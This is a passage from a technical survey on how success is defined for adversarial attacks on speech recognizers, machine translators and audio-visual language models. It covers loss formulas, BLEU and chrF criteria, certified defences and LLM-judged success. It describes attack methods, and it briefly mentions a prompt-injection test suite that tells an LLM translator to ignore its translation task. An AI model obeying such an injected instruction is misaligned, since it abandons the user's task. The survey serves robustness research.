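They then attacked the recognizer on 100 clips. The attacker knew about the defense and averaged the gradient over 16 random draws of noise.

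| DeepSpeech 2, $\sigma = 0.02$ | WER, no attack | WER, untargeted attack at 30 dB | WER, untargeted attack at 20 dB | SNR of targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 8% | 89% | 100% | 27 dB |
| Trained on noisy speech | 13% | 63% | 100% | 15 dB |
| Trained, with noise added in use | 19% | 46% | 77% | 8 dB |
| Trained, with noise added and ROVER | 14% | 46% | 77% | 8 dB |

The targeted attacker had to lower the signal-to-noise ratio from 27 to 8 decibels, which makes the noise clearly audible, with about nine times the amplitude. Even then the average WER against the target was 6%, compared with 0% on the undefended recognizer, so some of these attacks would fail under an exact-match rule. The last two rows show that ROVER makes the recognizer more accurate on clean speech but hardly more robust, so the protection comes from the added noise and the training.

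The abstract describes the strongest defense as robust to all attacks that use inaudible noise, which is fair for the targeted attacks. But an untargeted attack at 30 decibels, which the paper's rule of thumb treats as hard to hear, still made the system get 46% of the words wrong, so whether the defense held depends on whether the criterion is targeted or untargeted success.

### Center smoothing

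There is a gap between the WER certificate and a recognizer that votes. The proposition covers more than half of the individual noisy runs, whereas the user sees one combined sentence. Olivier and Raj state that the certificate applies to the voted transcript as well, but this doesn't follow. Suppose the speaker says "turn off the kitchen light" and ten runs give:

- "turn on the kitchen light" three times,
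- "turn off the chicken light" three times,
- "turn on a chicken flight" four times.

Six of the ten runs have a WER of 20%. Yet "on" and "chicken" get seven votes each, so ROVER returns "turn on the chicken light", with a WER of 40%.

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) offers a guarantee for the output itself. The method works for any output with a suitable measure of distance. It finds the smallest ball, under that distance, that contains at least half of the noisy outputs, and returns the ball's center. For transcripts, the natural choice is edit distance in words. WER doesn't quite fit because it divides by the length of the reference, so swapping the two texts can change its value.

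The proof adds one step to the previous result. Suppose that, for any perturbation within the allowed size, more than half of the noisy transcripts are within $e$ edits of the sentence returned for the clean clip. The smallest ball holding at least half of these transcripts then has a radius of at most $e$. It must share a transcript with the ball of radius $e$ around the clean clip's sentence, because that ball holds more than half of them. The shared transcript is within $e$ edits of both centers, so by the triangle inequality the two returned sentences differ by at most $2e$ edits.

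The best center can be too hard to compute, so Kumar and Goldstein return the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the rest. This can double the size of the ball and raises the bound to $3e$. In the 20-word example, 90% of the runs were within four edits of $s$. If $s$ is the returned sentence, noise at 58 decibels could change up to eight words in theory and up to twelve under the practical version. This guarantee is weak, but unlike the WER certificate, it applies to the sentence the user reads.

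Kumar and Goldstein mention speech-to-text systems but tested only systems that output images or boxes. By default they used 10,000 samples to find the center and a million to certify it. They used fewer for a face detector, and with one setting the median guarantee was an overlap of at least 80% between the original box around a face and the new one. Olivier and Raj note that center smoothing might give a tighter bound on the WER than their own method, but they leave the question open.

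### Certificates for speech and generated text since 2025

Most later work on generated output also sorts it into a few classes, as the WER question does. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) add noise to a picture and have a second model sort the written answers into classes such as harmful and harmless. They also found that certificates need fewer runs than people had assumed. With 100 runs, they got about half the average radius that 10,000 would give. On four graphics cards, those 100 runs took 2.8 seconds, compared with about 1.6 for a single answer. The radius also shrinks in the speech example. If 90 of 100 runs answer yes, we can be 99.9% confident only that $p$ is at least 0.775, which lowers the radius from 0.026 to 0.015.

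Certification could require even less computation. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, certify an image classifier's prediction with a single extra run instead of 1,950. But they guarantee only that, averaged over many inputs, at most 5% are approved even though an attacker has changed the prediction. Their method approved 56% of ImageNet images at a small radius, compared with 70% for ordinary smoothing. The same idea might work for a yes-or-no question about the WER, but it would only reduce the computation needed and would not enlarge the radius.

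The closest recent work on speech is also limited by a small radius. In *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) defend a voice assistant that listens and talks at the same time. A judge model sorts the assistant's replies into nine intents, and the certificate guarantees that the intent stays the same. They add the smoothing noise to the assistant's internal representation of the sound. With 1,000 runs per decision, they certified 47% of decisions at a radius of 0.5, close to the ceiling of 0.616 for that many runs. They estimate that this radius corresponds to noise 26 decibels below the level at which the speech would mask it. Their attacks used noise 0 to 20 decibels below that level, so the certificate covers none of them.

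The version they would deploy has no certificate. It is trained with the noise but runs only once, without noise. It cut the success rate from 91.7% to 8.3% for attacks that force a chosen reply. As with Olivier and Raj's recognizer, the measured protection extends to far louder noise than the proof covers.

Gaussian noise can't be added directly to text, because words are discrete. *AdaptDel* (2025) instead smooths text classifiers by deleting parts of the input at random. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) computes a certificate in one run of the classifier, without random sampling. Both use edit distance (also called Levenshtein distance) to limit the attacker's changes to the input, whereas the WER certificate uses it to limit changes in the output.

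## Machine translation: wrong output from an input that still means the same

Quiet noise leaves the words in a recording as they were, so the correct transcript stays the same. A translator reads text, and an attacker can only change text by changing letters or words that any reader can see. The change may also alter what the correct translation is. If "the shop opens at nine" becomes "the shop closes at nine", the translation ought to change too, and a criterion based only on the output would count a correct translation as a successful attack. Attacks on translators therefore need one rule for how wrong the output must be and another for how much of the input's meaning must survive. (In speech, a limit on the loudness of the noise takes the place of a rule about meaning.)

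### No shared words, or a chosen keyword

*Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018) sets two goals for an attack. In a non-overlapping attack, the new translation must differ from the original at every position. In a keyword attack, it must contain every word on a list the attacker chose. Both goals are harder than just changing the translation. An earlier attack could already change 98.8% of translations by replacing a single word, but the difference might be no more than an "a" or a "the".

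Let $z_t^{(w)}$ be the model's score for word $w$ at position $t$ of the output, and $s_t$ the word that originally stood there. The loss for the non-overlapping attack is

$$\sum_t \max\Big\{-\epsilon,\;\; z_t^{(s_t)} - \max_{w \neq s_t} z_t^{(w)}\Big\}$$

This is a hinge loss, much like Carlini and Wagner's frame-by-frame loss for speech. It falls steadily until the best alternative leads the original word by the margin $\epsilon$, then stays flat, so the attack concentrates on other positions.

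For a keyword $k$, the loss is

$$\min_t\, \max\Big\{-\epsilon,\;\; \max_{w \neq k} z_t^{(w)} - z_t^{(k)}\Big\}$$

Taking the minimum over positions selects the one where the keyword is closest to being the top-scoring word, so the attacker doesn't have to choose where it appears. For several keywords, the attack sums their losses and masks any position that a keyword already occupies.

Gradient descent changes the numerical vector that represents each word, and the result usually isn't the vector of any real word. When Cheng and colleagues finished the search before choosing the nearest real words, all 100 of their test attacks failed. Their method instead converts the vectors back to real words after every step and adds a penalty to keep the number of changed words low.

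They attacked an English–German translator on 500 sentences with an average of 11.5 words:

| Goal | Success rate | Average number of words changed |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 89.4% | 3.5 |
| One keyword | 100% | 1.8 |
| Two keywords | 91.0% | 4.0 |
| Three keywords | 69.6% | 5.3 |

These are large changes for such short sentences. The non-overlapping attack replaced about 30% of the words, turning "A child is splashing in the water" into "A children is unionists in the water". To get the German keywords "Hund sitzt" ("dog sits"), the attack put "dog" into a sentence about two men in swim trunks, so a translation containing "Hund" is partly correct.

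The evidence that the inputs kept their meaning is weak. Cheng and colleagues ran a sentiment classifier on 500 inputs from a similar attack on a summarizer, and the predicted sentiment changed for only 2.2% of them. But a sentence's sentiment can stay the same even when its subject changes completely.

"No overlap" also allows the two outputs to share words, because the attack compares them position by position. In one of the paper's successful attacks on the summarizer, the output changes from "asia 's leaders are a man of the world" to "a vision for the world", which shares three words with the original. An extra word at the start would also shift every later word out of position, a problem that edit distance solves for transcripts.

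### Goal functions and constraints

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a Python toolkit in which a goal function decides from the output whether the attack worked, and separate constraints decide whether the changed input is acceptable. Two more components propose changes and search through them. Foolbox looks for the smallest perturbation that meets its criterion, whereas TextAttack's constraints are yes-or-no tests. They can limit the number of changed words, forbid new grammatical errors or require a replacement to be the same part of speech as the original word. They can also set a minimum similarity between sentence encodings, which are vectors that a neural network computes to represent meaning.

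For models that output text, the toolkit has two goal functions. One requires that the new output share no words with the original output, in any position. The other minimizes BLEU, a score of word overlap between two texts. The main paper describes a comparison with the model's original output, but a companion paper by Morris, Yoo and Qi (2020), also titled *TextAttack*, describes a comparison with the correct output. Studies of speech are also ambiguous about which reference they use. Both goal functions work on any model that turns text into text, because they require only that the model return a string.

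Of the 16 ready-made attacks in the main paper, two target output text, and the paper lists no constraint on meaning for either. Whether the input keeps its meaning therefore depends on the changes each attack is allowed to propose. One, a version of *Seq2Sick*, swaps in words with similar meanings, and the other only changes inflections, such as "go" to "goes".

### Halving the BLEU score

BLEU measures how many of the output's word sequences, from single words up to four words in a row, also occur in a reference translation. If $p_n$ is that share for sequences of length $n$, then

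$$\text{BLEU} = B \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $B$ is a penalty for outputs that are shorter than the reference. A common criterion, which goes back to a 2018 study by Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, counts an attack as successful if it cuts BLEU by more than half:

$$\frac{\text{BLEU}(y,\, f(x'))}{\text{BLEU}(y,\, f(x))} < \frac12$$

Here $x$ is the original sentence, $x'$ the changed one, $y$ the reference translation and $f$ the translator. Dividing by the original score makes sense because even a good translation rarely matches the reference word for word.

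The cutoff depends on where the errors fall as well as how many there are. Suppose a ten-word translation matched its reference perfectly before the attack:

| Words now wrong | $p_1, p_2, p_3, p_4$ | BLEU | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 9/10, 7/9, 5/8, 3/7 | 0.66 | no |
| 5th and 6th | 8/10, 6/9, 4/8, 2/7 | 0.53 | no |
| 4th and 7th | 8/10, 5/9, 2/8, 0/7 | 0 | yes |

The last two rows both have a word error rate (WER) of 20%. Software usually replaces the zero in the last row with a small number, which gives a BLEU of about 0.3, still less than half. A correct synonym is penalized as much as a wrong word.

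*TransFool* (Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard, 2023) uses the halving rule to score success. The attack minimizes a loss with three terms, which make the reference translation less likely, keep each word close to the original in meaning and keep the sentence fluent. After each step, it maps the result back to real words. If this produces a new sentence, the attack translates it and stops once BLEU is at most 40% of its original value, a slightly stricter cutoff than the halving rule.

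They compared it with two older attacks on an English–French translator:

| Attack | Success rate | Similarity of inputs, all sentences | Similarity of inputs, successes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TransFool* | 69.4% | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Swapping in neighboring words | 36.5% | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| *Seq2Sick*, adapted | 27.0% | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Similarity is measured between sentence encodings, and identical sentences score 1. The average of 0.75 for *Seq2Sick* comes mostly from failed attacks, whose inputs scored about 0.82. Successful attacks changed the sentence far more. Average similarity and success rate can therefore both look good even when few sentences meet both criteria at once.

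In one *TransFool* example, "The most eager is Oregon" becomes "The most eager is Quebec". The French output correctly says "Le Québec" but leaves out "the most eager is". BLEU penalizes the omission, but it also penalizes the correct name because the reference still mentions Oregon. Sadrizadeh and colleagues reasonably argue that a good translator should cope with a different name, but then the reference should have the new name too.

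To isolate the translator's errors, they used another model to translate the French back into English and compared the result with the input. On BLEURT-20, a learned measure of similarity, original sentences scored 0.81 and changed ones 0.73. A correctly translated "Quebec" doesn't count as an error in this test, so the remaining drop suggests real but moderate damage. Some of the drop could come from awkward wording in the changed sentences. A survey of successful attacks also suggests real damage, because people rated the reference as a better translation of the changed sentence than the model's output, even though the reference was written for the original sentence.

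The attack also transfers between languages. It succeeded on 61% of sentences against an English–French translator, using gradients from an English–German translator and only the outputs of the English–French one. As with speech, transfer is much easier when any bad output counts as success.

### Moving the cutoff

Sadrizadeh, Barbier and colleagues (2023), in *A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models*, show how much an attack's success rate depends on the required drop in BLEU. Their attack learns a probability for every possible word at each position, draws 100 sentences from these probabilities and keeps the one whose translation has the lowest BLEU. It cut BLEU by more than half for about 72% of English–French sentences. If a drop of 30% is enough, the success rate is above 90%.

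The choice of score matters even more. In the same test, BLEU fell by 68% on average, but chrF fell by only 26%. chrF compares sequences of characters instead of words, so a different word ending lowers it only slightly. If the 26% is an average over sentences, and no sentence's score rose, at most 52% of the sentences can have lost half or more of their chrF.

One example shows how BLEU can exaggerate the damage an attack does. The attack changed "working group" to "working Players", and the German translation kept "Working Players" in English. The translation also replaced "Am Vormittag" with "Während des Vormittags". Both phrases mean "during the morning", but only "Am Vormittag" matches the reference.

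Keeping the worst of 100 draws also helps the attacker, just as repeated attempts do against a CAPTCHA, so an attack that submits only one sentence is at a disadvantage in the comparison.

### Weighing the two kinds of damage

A criterion from Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, covers both rules with a single number. Let $s$ be the similarity between the original and the changed source sentence, from 0 to 1, and let $q$ be a score of translation quality. The damage to the translation is the relative drop in quality, or zero if the quality has not dropped:

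$$d = \max\left(0,\; \frac{q(y, f(x)) - q(y, f(x'))}{q(y, f(x))}\right)$$

The attack succeeds if

$$S = s + d > 1$$

This is the same as $d > 1 - s$, which means that the translation has lost more than the source has.

In one of the paper's two French–English examples, the attack misspells three words of "Ils le réinvestissent directement en engageant plus de procès", and the translation changes from "They direct it directly by engaging more cases" to "de plus". The source similarity is 80.89 out of 100 and translation quality drops by 84.06%, both measured with chrF in each example, so $S = 0.81 + 0.84 = 1.65$, a clear success.

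In the other example, "C'était en Juillet 1969" becomes "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969", and the translation changes from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969". The source similarity is 54.46 and the measured drop is zero, so $S = 0.54$ and the attack fails.

That second verdict is hard to accept, because the French still means the same despite its two typos, while the English has lost the month. The measured drop is zero because the reference is "This is from July, 1969", and the damaged translation gains as much by matching "This is" as it loses by omitting "July". The source score is low because two typos are a large part of such a short sentence.

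Michel and colleagues also collected human ratings, on this scale:

| Rating | Meaning of the two sentences |
|---|---|
| 0 | completely different, or one sentence makes no sense |
| 1 | same topic, different meaning |
| 2 | some key information differs |
| 3 | only details differ |
| 4 | essentially equal, but some wording is unnatural |
| 5 | essentially equal, and both are well formed |

Two people rated each pair, and an expert decided when they disagreed. If a rater gave the French pair in the July example a 4, and the English translation's rating against its reference fell from 4 to 2, $s$ would be 0.8 and $d$ would be 0.5. $S$ would then be 1.3, and the example would count as a success instead of a failure.

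The ratings covered 900 pairs of French source sentences and 1,200 pairs of English translations. Their correlations with three automatic scores were:

| | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| French source sentences | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| English translations | 0.357 | 0.478 | 0.497 |

METEOR is a word-based score that also accepts synonyms and words with the same stem. chrF correlated best with the ratings in both languages, though its lead over METEOR in English was not statistically significant. But a correlation of 0.5 to 0.6 accounts for only about a quarter to a third of the variation in the ratings. For French sentences with swapped letters, the correlation was 0.38.

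### Why only the letter swaps passed

They then tested three versions of an attack that uses gradients to choose three words to replace. The first could use any word in the vocabulary, while the second could use only the original word's ten nearest neighbors among the model's word vectors. The third swapped letters inside the original word, as in "Puorquoi" for "Pourquoi", and had to produce a word missing from the model's vocabulary. The tests covered twelve translation models, with three source languages, two network designs and two ways of splitting text into units.

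| Replacement | Average $s$ plus average $d$ | Translators with a sum above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.93–1.01 | 1 of 12 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.91–0.98 | 0 of 12 |
| Swapped letters | 1.03–1.10 | 12 of 12 |

As Michel and colleagues conclude, only the letter swaps consistently passed, but the margins are small and partly reflect the choice of chrF. A word with two swapped letters keeps most of its original character sequences, while a synonym may keep none. When measured with METEOR, the nearest neighbors preserved the Czech and German source sentences better than the letter swaps did. The table's values are also sums of averages, so they don't show the share of sentences with $S$ above 1.

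The strongest argument for requiring attacks to preserve meaning comes from training. Researchers trained translation models on attacked sentences, using the translation of the original sentence as the correct answer. If an attack has changed what a sentence means, that translation is wrong, and the model learns from a mistake. For French, training on unrestricted replacements lowered chrF on ordinary test sentences from 55.7 to 53.4. Training on letter swaps left it at 55.6 and reduced the damage from later letter-swap attacks from 24% to 16%.

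### What adding the scores assumes

An attacker who changes nothing has $s = 1$ and $d = 0$, so $S$ is exactly 1, which is the threshold. A single typo with $s = 0.98$ and $d = 0.03$ passes, although the translation has hardly changed. An attack with $s = 0.3$ and $d = 0.8$ also passes, although little of the original sentence is left. Because the scores are added, a high value of one can make up for a low value of the other. Separate minimums, such as 0.8 for $s$ and 0.5 for $d$, would exclude both cases. Michel and colleagues recommend reporting both scores, and the sum only where people need a single number.

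The sum also depends on a change to the source producing a change of similar size in the translation, which grammar can prevent. Suppose an attacker changes "He is old and tired" to "She is old and tired". A perfect French translator goes from "Il est vieux et fatigué" to "Elle est vieille et fatiguée". This changes three of the five French words, though the attacker changed only one of the five English words. Counting matching words, $s$ is 0.8 and $d$ is 0.6, so $S$ is 1.4 and a flawless translation counts as a successful attack. If people rated both pairs 2 out of 5 for meaning, $s$ would be 0.4 and $d$ still 0.6. The sum would be exactly 1 and the attack would fail, as it should. The idea behind the rule is sound, but the scores need to measure meaning.

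Sentence encodings come closer to that, though they also have weaknesses. *destroR* (2025), a study of attacks on Bangla text classifiers, enforces the rule about meaning by requiring a minimum similarity between encodings. According to the study, this measure can overstate the similarity of very short texts, and no people have checked the results.

Whether an attack passes narrowly or comfortably can depend on which scores are used. For *TransFool* on English–French, the average similarity of encodings was 0.85. Adding the average drop in BLEU gives 1.42, while adding the average drop in chrF gives 1.08. In a version of the attack that used BLEURT-20 throughout, the similarity was 0.64 and the drop was 0.56, for a sum of 1.20.

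### An attack that learns to predict BLEU

BLEU has no useful gradient, for the same reason that the WER has none. Houdini got around this by using the error rate as a fixed weight. Burnyshev, Kostenok and Zaytsev (2023), in *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks*, train a differentiable stand-in instead:

1. They translate many sentences and compute the real BLEU of each translation.
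2. They add extra layers on top of the translator's encoder and train them to predict that BLEU from $z$, the encoder's representation of the source sentence.
3. During the attack, they move $z$ in the direction that lowers the prediction.

If $g(z)$ is the predicted BLEU, each step of the attack is

$$z \leftarrow z + \varepsilon\, \nabla_z\, (g(z) - 1)^2$$

A perfect BLEU score is 1, so the step pushes the prediction away from a perfect score. The decoder then translates the altered $z$. A real attacker would need to change the input, so a variant uses the same gradient to replace words there. In one example, splitting "gallon" into "gall on" leaves the Russian word for "gallon" intact but changes an earlier verb, so that cars "receive" miles instead of driving them.

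The predictor's input is only the source sentence, not the translation. It can learn which sentences tend to be hard to translate, but lowering the predicted BLEU doesn't necessarily lower the real BLEU. Burnyshev and colleagues don't report how accurate the predictor is.

They compared it with a plain gradient attack and with random typos. For each, they took the similarity between the original and changed source and subtracted the similarity between the two translations. A positive difference means that the translation changed more than the source:

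| Similarity score | Learned BLEU | Plain gradient | Random typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| chrF | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Sentence encodings | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| BERTScore | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

(BERTScore compares words using vectors that depend on their context.) This criterion is nearly the same as Michel and colleagues' rule with the clean translation as the reference, so a difference of 0.25 corresponds to an $S$ of 1.25.

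Burnyshev and colleagues conclude that translation models are robust because the output changes roughly in proportion to the input. The last two rows support this, but when measured by BLEU or chrF, all three attacks damaged the translation more than the source. The learned BLEU attack was also weaker than random typos on most measures, so it isn't a demanding test. Random typos are a limited test too, because they can garble the input. One attacked sentence reads "arCs egt myna emro ielsm to het gllnoa", which few people would call unchanged.

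*TransFool* gives a reason to doubt the general conclusion. On BLEURT-20, a score meant to capture meaning, its changed English sentences had a similarity of 0.66 to the originals, while the translations had a similarity of 0.49. A better attack can apparently change translations more than it changes their sources, so the translators may have been robust mainly to the attacks in this comparison.

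### Language models that write harder sentences

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used large language models to write the attacks, and some have dropped the requirement that the altered input keep its meaning. In *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts*, Zouhar, Xu and colleagues (2025) give a language model a sentence and its translation and ask it to make the sentence harder to translate. The model then receives the new translation and tries again, up to ten times. The translators they attack include Google Translate and language models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

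The method has no cutoff for success. It keeps whichever version has the lowest quality estimate, a score from 0 to 100 that compares a translation with its source and needs no reference. This solves the "Quebec" problem, because the French is compared with the sentence about Quebec. An input can therefore change its meaning without making a correct translation look wrong, as when "Another one has been found!" became "Another rabbit hole of lies was found!" However, the result shows how badly a model translates difficult sentences, not whether a harmless edit can break a translation that was fine before.

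| Sentences | Quality estimate by Gemini | Quality estimate by MetricX | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.8 | 87.3 | 92.9 |
| Rewritten | 67.5 | 76.8 | 82.7 |
| Written from scratch, with feedback | 45.4 | 57.9 | 29.8 |

MetricX is a model trained to score translations. The attack looks much stronger on sentences written from scratch, but those sentences hardly sound human. Sentences rewritten to be hard for Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate were only partly as hard for OpenAI's o4-mini. They lowered average translation quality from 89.2 to 77.4 for Gemini and from 92.0 to 86.2 for o4-mini.

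Keeping the lowest score also exaggerates the damage a little, since it favors sentences that the judge happened to score too low. When a language model wrote sentences without seeing any translations, Gemini's estimate averaged 81.9, and taking the worst of every ten lowered it to 73.9. However, human experts confirmed that the rewritten sentences were harder to translate.

*Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to replace the words of a sentence without regard for its original meaning. A report about the Iraq Study Group turned into "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today". Constraints on fluency and grammar keep the search from producing nonsense. Averaged over three translators and five languages, translation quality on xCOMET, a learned score from 0 to 1, fell from 0.93 to 0.82, compared with 0.88 for ordinary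 paraphrasing.

*Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues, 2026) only loosely requires rewrites to keep the original meaning. It trains a language model by reinforcement learning to rewrite sentences so that two conventional translation systems translate them badly. The reward includes five times the drop in estimated translation quality. It also adds 0.4 if the rewrite's encoding similarity to the original is at least 0.70, and subtracts 0.4 otherwise. Falling below that threshold therefore lowers the reward by 0.8, which an additional quality drop of 0.16 offsets ($5 \times 0.16 = 0.8$). The model can thus give up similarity for a larger drop in quality, much as an attacker can under the sum used by Michel and colleagues.

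The trained model lowered the average quality estimate from 0.63 to 0.48, whereas the same model without training left it at 0.64. In another run, the reward was a score that predicts difficulty from the source sentence alone. The model learned to produce rewrites that were scored as harder but translated no worse, with a quality estimate of 0.66. Training for too long had a similar effect, with the model putting "high high" into almost every rewrite.

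Other criteria use neither BLEU nor similarity between sources. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes noise that makes a speech translator output a meaning chosen by the attacker. It scores the output by semantic similarity to the chosen text, which makes sense because many wordings would serve the attacker equally well.

A language model used as a translator can also fail by not translating at all. In *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024) prefix a question with an instruction to ignore the translation task and answer the question. A translator should translate both the instruction and the question, so the attack succeeds if the model answers instead, even if the answer is fluent and true.

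## Models that answer in their own words: another model judges success

A model can describe a video correctly in many different wordings, so no single text can serve as the correct answer. In *SOUNDBREAK*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) changed only the sound to attack models that take sound, video and text. For the longest answers, they counted an attack as successful if another language model judged the answer to the clean clip correct and the answer to the attacked clip incorrect. This method handles rewording much better than edit distance does, but the judge's mistakes can count as successful attacks.

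### Why edit distance fails

If the reference description is "a man is washing dishes in the kitchen", the correct description "someone stands at the sink cleaning plates" has a word error rate (WER) of 100%, while the wrong description "a man is washing windows in the kitchen" has a WER of only 12.5%. For transcripts, the model's own answer to the clean input can serve as the reference, but that doesn't help here because the answer under attack may be a different correct one. Scores such as chrF also reward shared spelling, and in translation they tracked human ratings of meaning only moderately well.

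Short factual answers have the same problem. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had people label 141 answers from two language models. A rule requiring an exact match with a reference answer rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. A rule accepting any answer that contained a reference answer rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted two wrong ones. An attack scored by exact match would therefore skip many questions that the model had answered correctly, and on the rest it could succeed just by changing the wording of the model's answer.

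### One noise for many videos

Hussain and colleagues mainly attacked VideoLLaMA 2, and ran fewer tests on Qwen 2.5 Omni and Qwen 3 Omni. They used three collections of videos with questions:

- AVQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday scenes and sounds.
- Music-AVQA asks for short answers about musical performances.
- AVSD has home videos, which the model has to describe in its own words.

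The judge scored only AVSD. For the other two, an answer had to match the correct one.

The noise is a single clip that the attacker adds to every recording, like the universal noise against DeepSpeech. It lasts ten seconds and repeats if the recording is longer. The attacker, who has full access to the model, starts with the sound of ringing bells and adjusts it over many training videos.

The noise limits were very loose. They capped each sample at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 1.0, on a scale where 1 is the loudest possible sound. The loosest limit for the DeepSpeech noise was about 0.012 on this scale.

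They tried six objectives separately and then all six together. Some of them act on attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input influences the model's calculations. The table shows success rates for noise trained on AVQA for 150 passes through the training videos:

| Objective of the noise | AVQA | Music-AVQA | AVSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the correct answer less likely | 10.3% | 10.7% | 50.4% |
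| Change the sound encoder's output | 89.1% | 12.9% | 57.0% |
| Reduce attention to the video | 18.7% | 7.9% | 49.3% |
| Increase attention to the sound | 56.2% | 9.8% | 43.9% |
| Randomize attention | 17.2% | 9.8% | 45.7% |
| Change the values inside each layer | 15.1% | 10.3% | 41.5% |
| All six | 96.0% | 13.8% | 59.5% |

With all six objectives, accuracy on AVQA fell from 95.6% to 3.9%. Guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time, so the noise did more than stop the model from using the audio. The model's average confidence in its output stayed high, at 0.85 when the attack succeeded, compared with 0.93 for the clean clips.

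The ranking of the objectives depends on how much the noise was trained. Noise trained to make the correct answer less likely succeeded only 10% of the time in this comparison, but 93% of the time with more training videos and steps. Success also depends on the kind of sound. Noise trained on Music-AVQA to change the encoder's output succeeded on 89% of the music questions but only 2.3% of the AVQA ones.

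Hussain and colleagues also report that attacks rarely transfer between models, but their test can't show much about transfer because the attack barely worked on the models it was made for. They used the objective that had succeeded only 10% of the time on VideoLLaMA 2. Noise made for that model succeeded on 4.6% and 3.6% of questions for the two Qwen models, and noise made for the Qwen models themselves did little better, at 5.1% and 4.4%.

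### The same noise on a speech recognizer

They then added the noise made for VideoLLaMA 2 to audiobook clips and ran Whisper Large-v2 on them. They report the rise in WER over the clean clips and a success rate, but give no WER threshold for success. The signal-to-noise ratio here ignores differences in overall volume.

| Objective of the noise | Signal-to-noise ratio | Success on Whisper | Rise in WER |
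|---|---|---|---|
| Make the correct answer less likely | −11.5 dB | 98.2% | 97.2 points |
| Change the sound encoder's output | −1.8 dB | 97.4% | 95.9 points |
| Reduce attention to the video | −1.0 dB | 18.0% | 10.0 points |
| Increase attention to the sound | 0.3 dB | 9.3% | 4.7 points |
| Randomize attention | 0.1 dB | 11.3% | 6.2 points |
| Change the values inside each layer | 0.6 dB | 7.4% | 3.6 points |
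| All six | −6.2 dB | 66.9% | 49.1 points |

All of the attacks are easy to hear at these levels. In the attack with a 96% success rate on AVQA, the noise has about four times the energy of the original sound.

Hussain and colleagues conclude that speech recognizers respond mainly to the amount of distortion. That fits the result for the loudest noise, which has 14 times the energy of the speech and probably drowns it out. But the noise aimed at the sound encoder raised the WER by 96 points, while the combined noise, with almost three times as much energy, raised it by only 49, so the structure of the noise must matter as well. Hussain and colleagues give no results for ordinary noise or the unaltered bells at the same loudness.

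### Only answers that were right before

The success rate leaves out every question that the model got wrong on the clean clip:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{answers that were correct before the attack and wrong after it}}{\text{answers that were correct before the attack}}$$

As when researchers test only clips that a recognizer transcribes perfectly, this keeps the attack from getting credit for the model's own mistakes.

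The choice of denominator makes a large difference for weak attacks. VideoLLaMA 2 answered 80.7% of 2,000 Music-AVQA questions correctly, or 1,614. With the noise that reduces attention to the video, it got 22.3% of all questions wrong, compared with 19.3% without noise. The success rate was 7.9% of the 1,614, so about 128 correct answers became wrong. But the total number of correct answers fell by only 60, so the noise must also have corrected about 68 wrong ones. The success rate ignores these corrections, so noise that randomly corrects as many answers as it breaks still looks like a working attack.

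This calculation assumes that the paper's tables describe the same test, which is doubtful for AVQA. The same objective has a success rate of 18.7% there, so accuracy should be at most 82%, even if the noise corrected every answer that had been wrong, but the reported accuracy is 92%.

The denominator also changes from model to model. If one model answers 95% of the questions correctly and another 50%, their success rates are computed over different questions, and the weaker model's may include mostly easy ones.

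For AVSD, Hussain and colleagues don't report how many clean descriptions the judge accepted. *VideoLLaMA 2* (2024), the model's technical report, gives 57.2% on AVSD under a different scoring method. If the judge accepted about that many, a success rate of 59.5% means the attack caused it to reject about 34% of all descriptions that it would otherwise have accepted. The appendix on the judge is less clear than the formula, because it defines the rate as a fraction of "samples" without restricting them to those answered correctly.

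### When the judge is wrong

The judge is gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. It receives a caption, a summary, and questions and answers about the video, along with one description to grade. Its instructions are to accept paraphrases and small omissions, and to reject descriptions that get the main person, action or setting wrong. It grades the clean and attacked descriptions separately. The study used no human annotation, so it did not measure the judge's error rate.

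Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 5% of correct descriptions, and the attack changes the wording but never makes a description wrong. Out of 1,000 correct clean descriptions, the judge accepts 950, and the attack's success rate is calculated over these. The 950 attacked descriptions are also correct, but the judge rejects about 48 of them, so the measured success rate is 5% even though the attack did no damage.

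Wrongly accepted descriptions add to this. If the judge misses an error in the clean description and catches the same error in the attacked one, that counts as a success too. Let $c$ be the share of clean descriptions that are correct, $r$ the share of correct descriptions that the judge rejects, and $s$ the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The success rate of a harmless attack is then

$$\frac{c(1-r)\,r + (1-c)\,s(1-s)}{c(1-r) + (1-c)\,s}$$

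The formula assumes that the judge's two verdicts on a video are independent, so it somewhat overestimates false successes. If the judge rejects a correct description because the reference leaves something out, it will probably reject the reworded version too. That video is then not counted, so it adds no false success.

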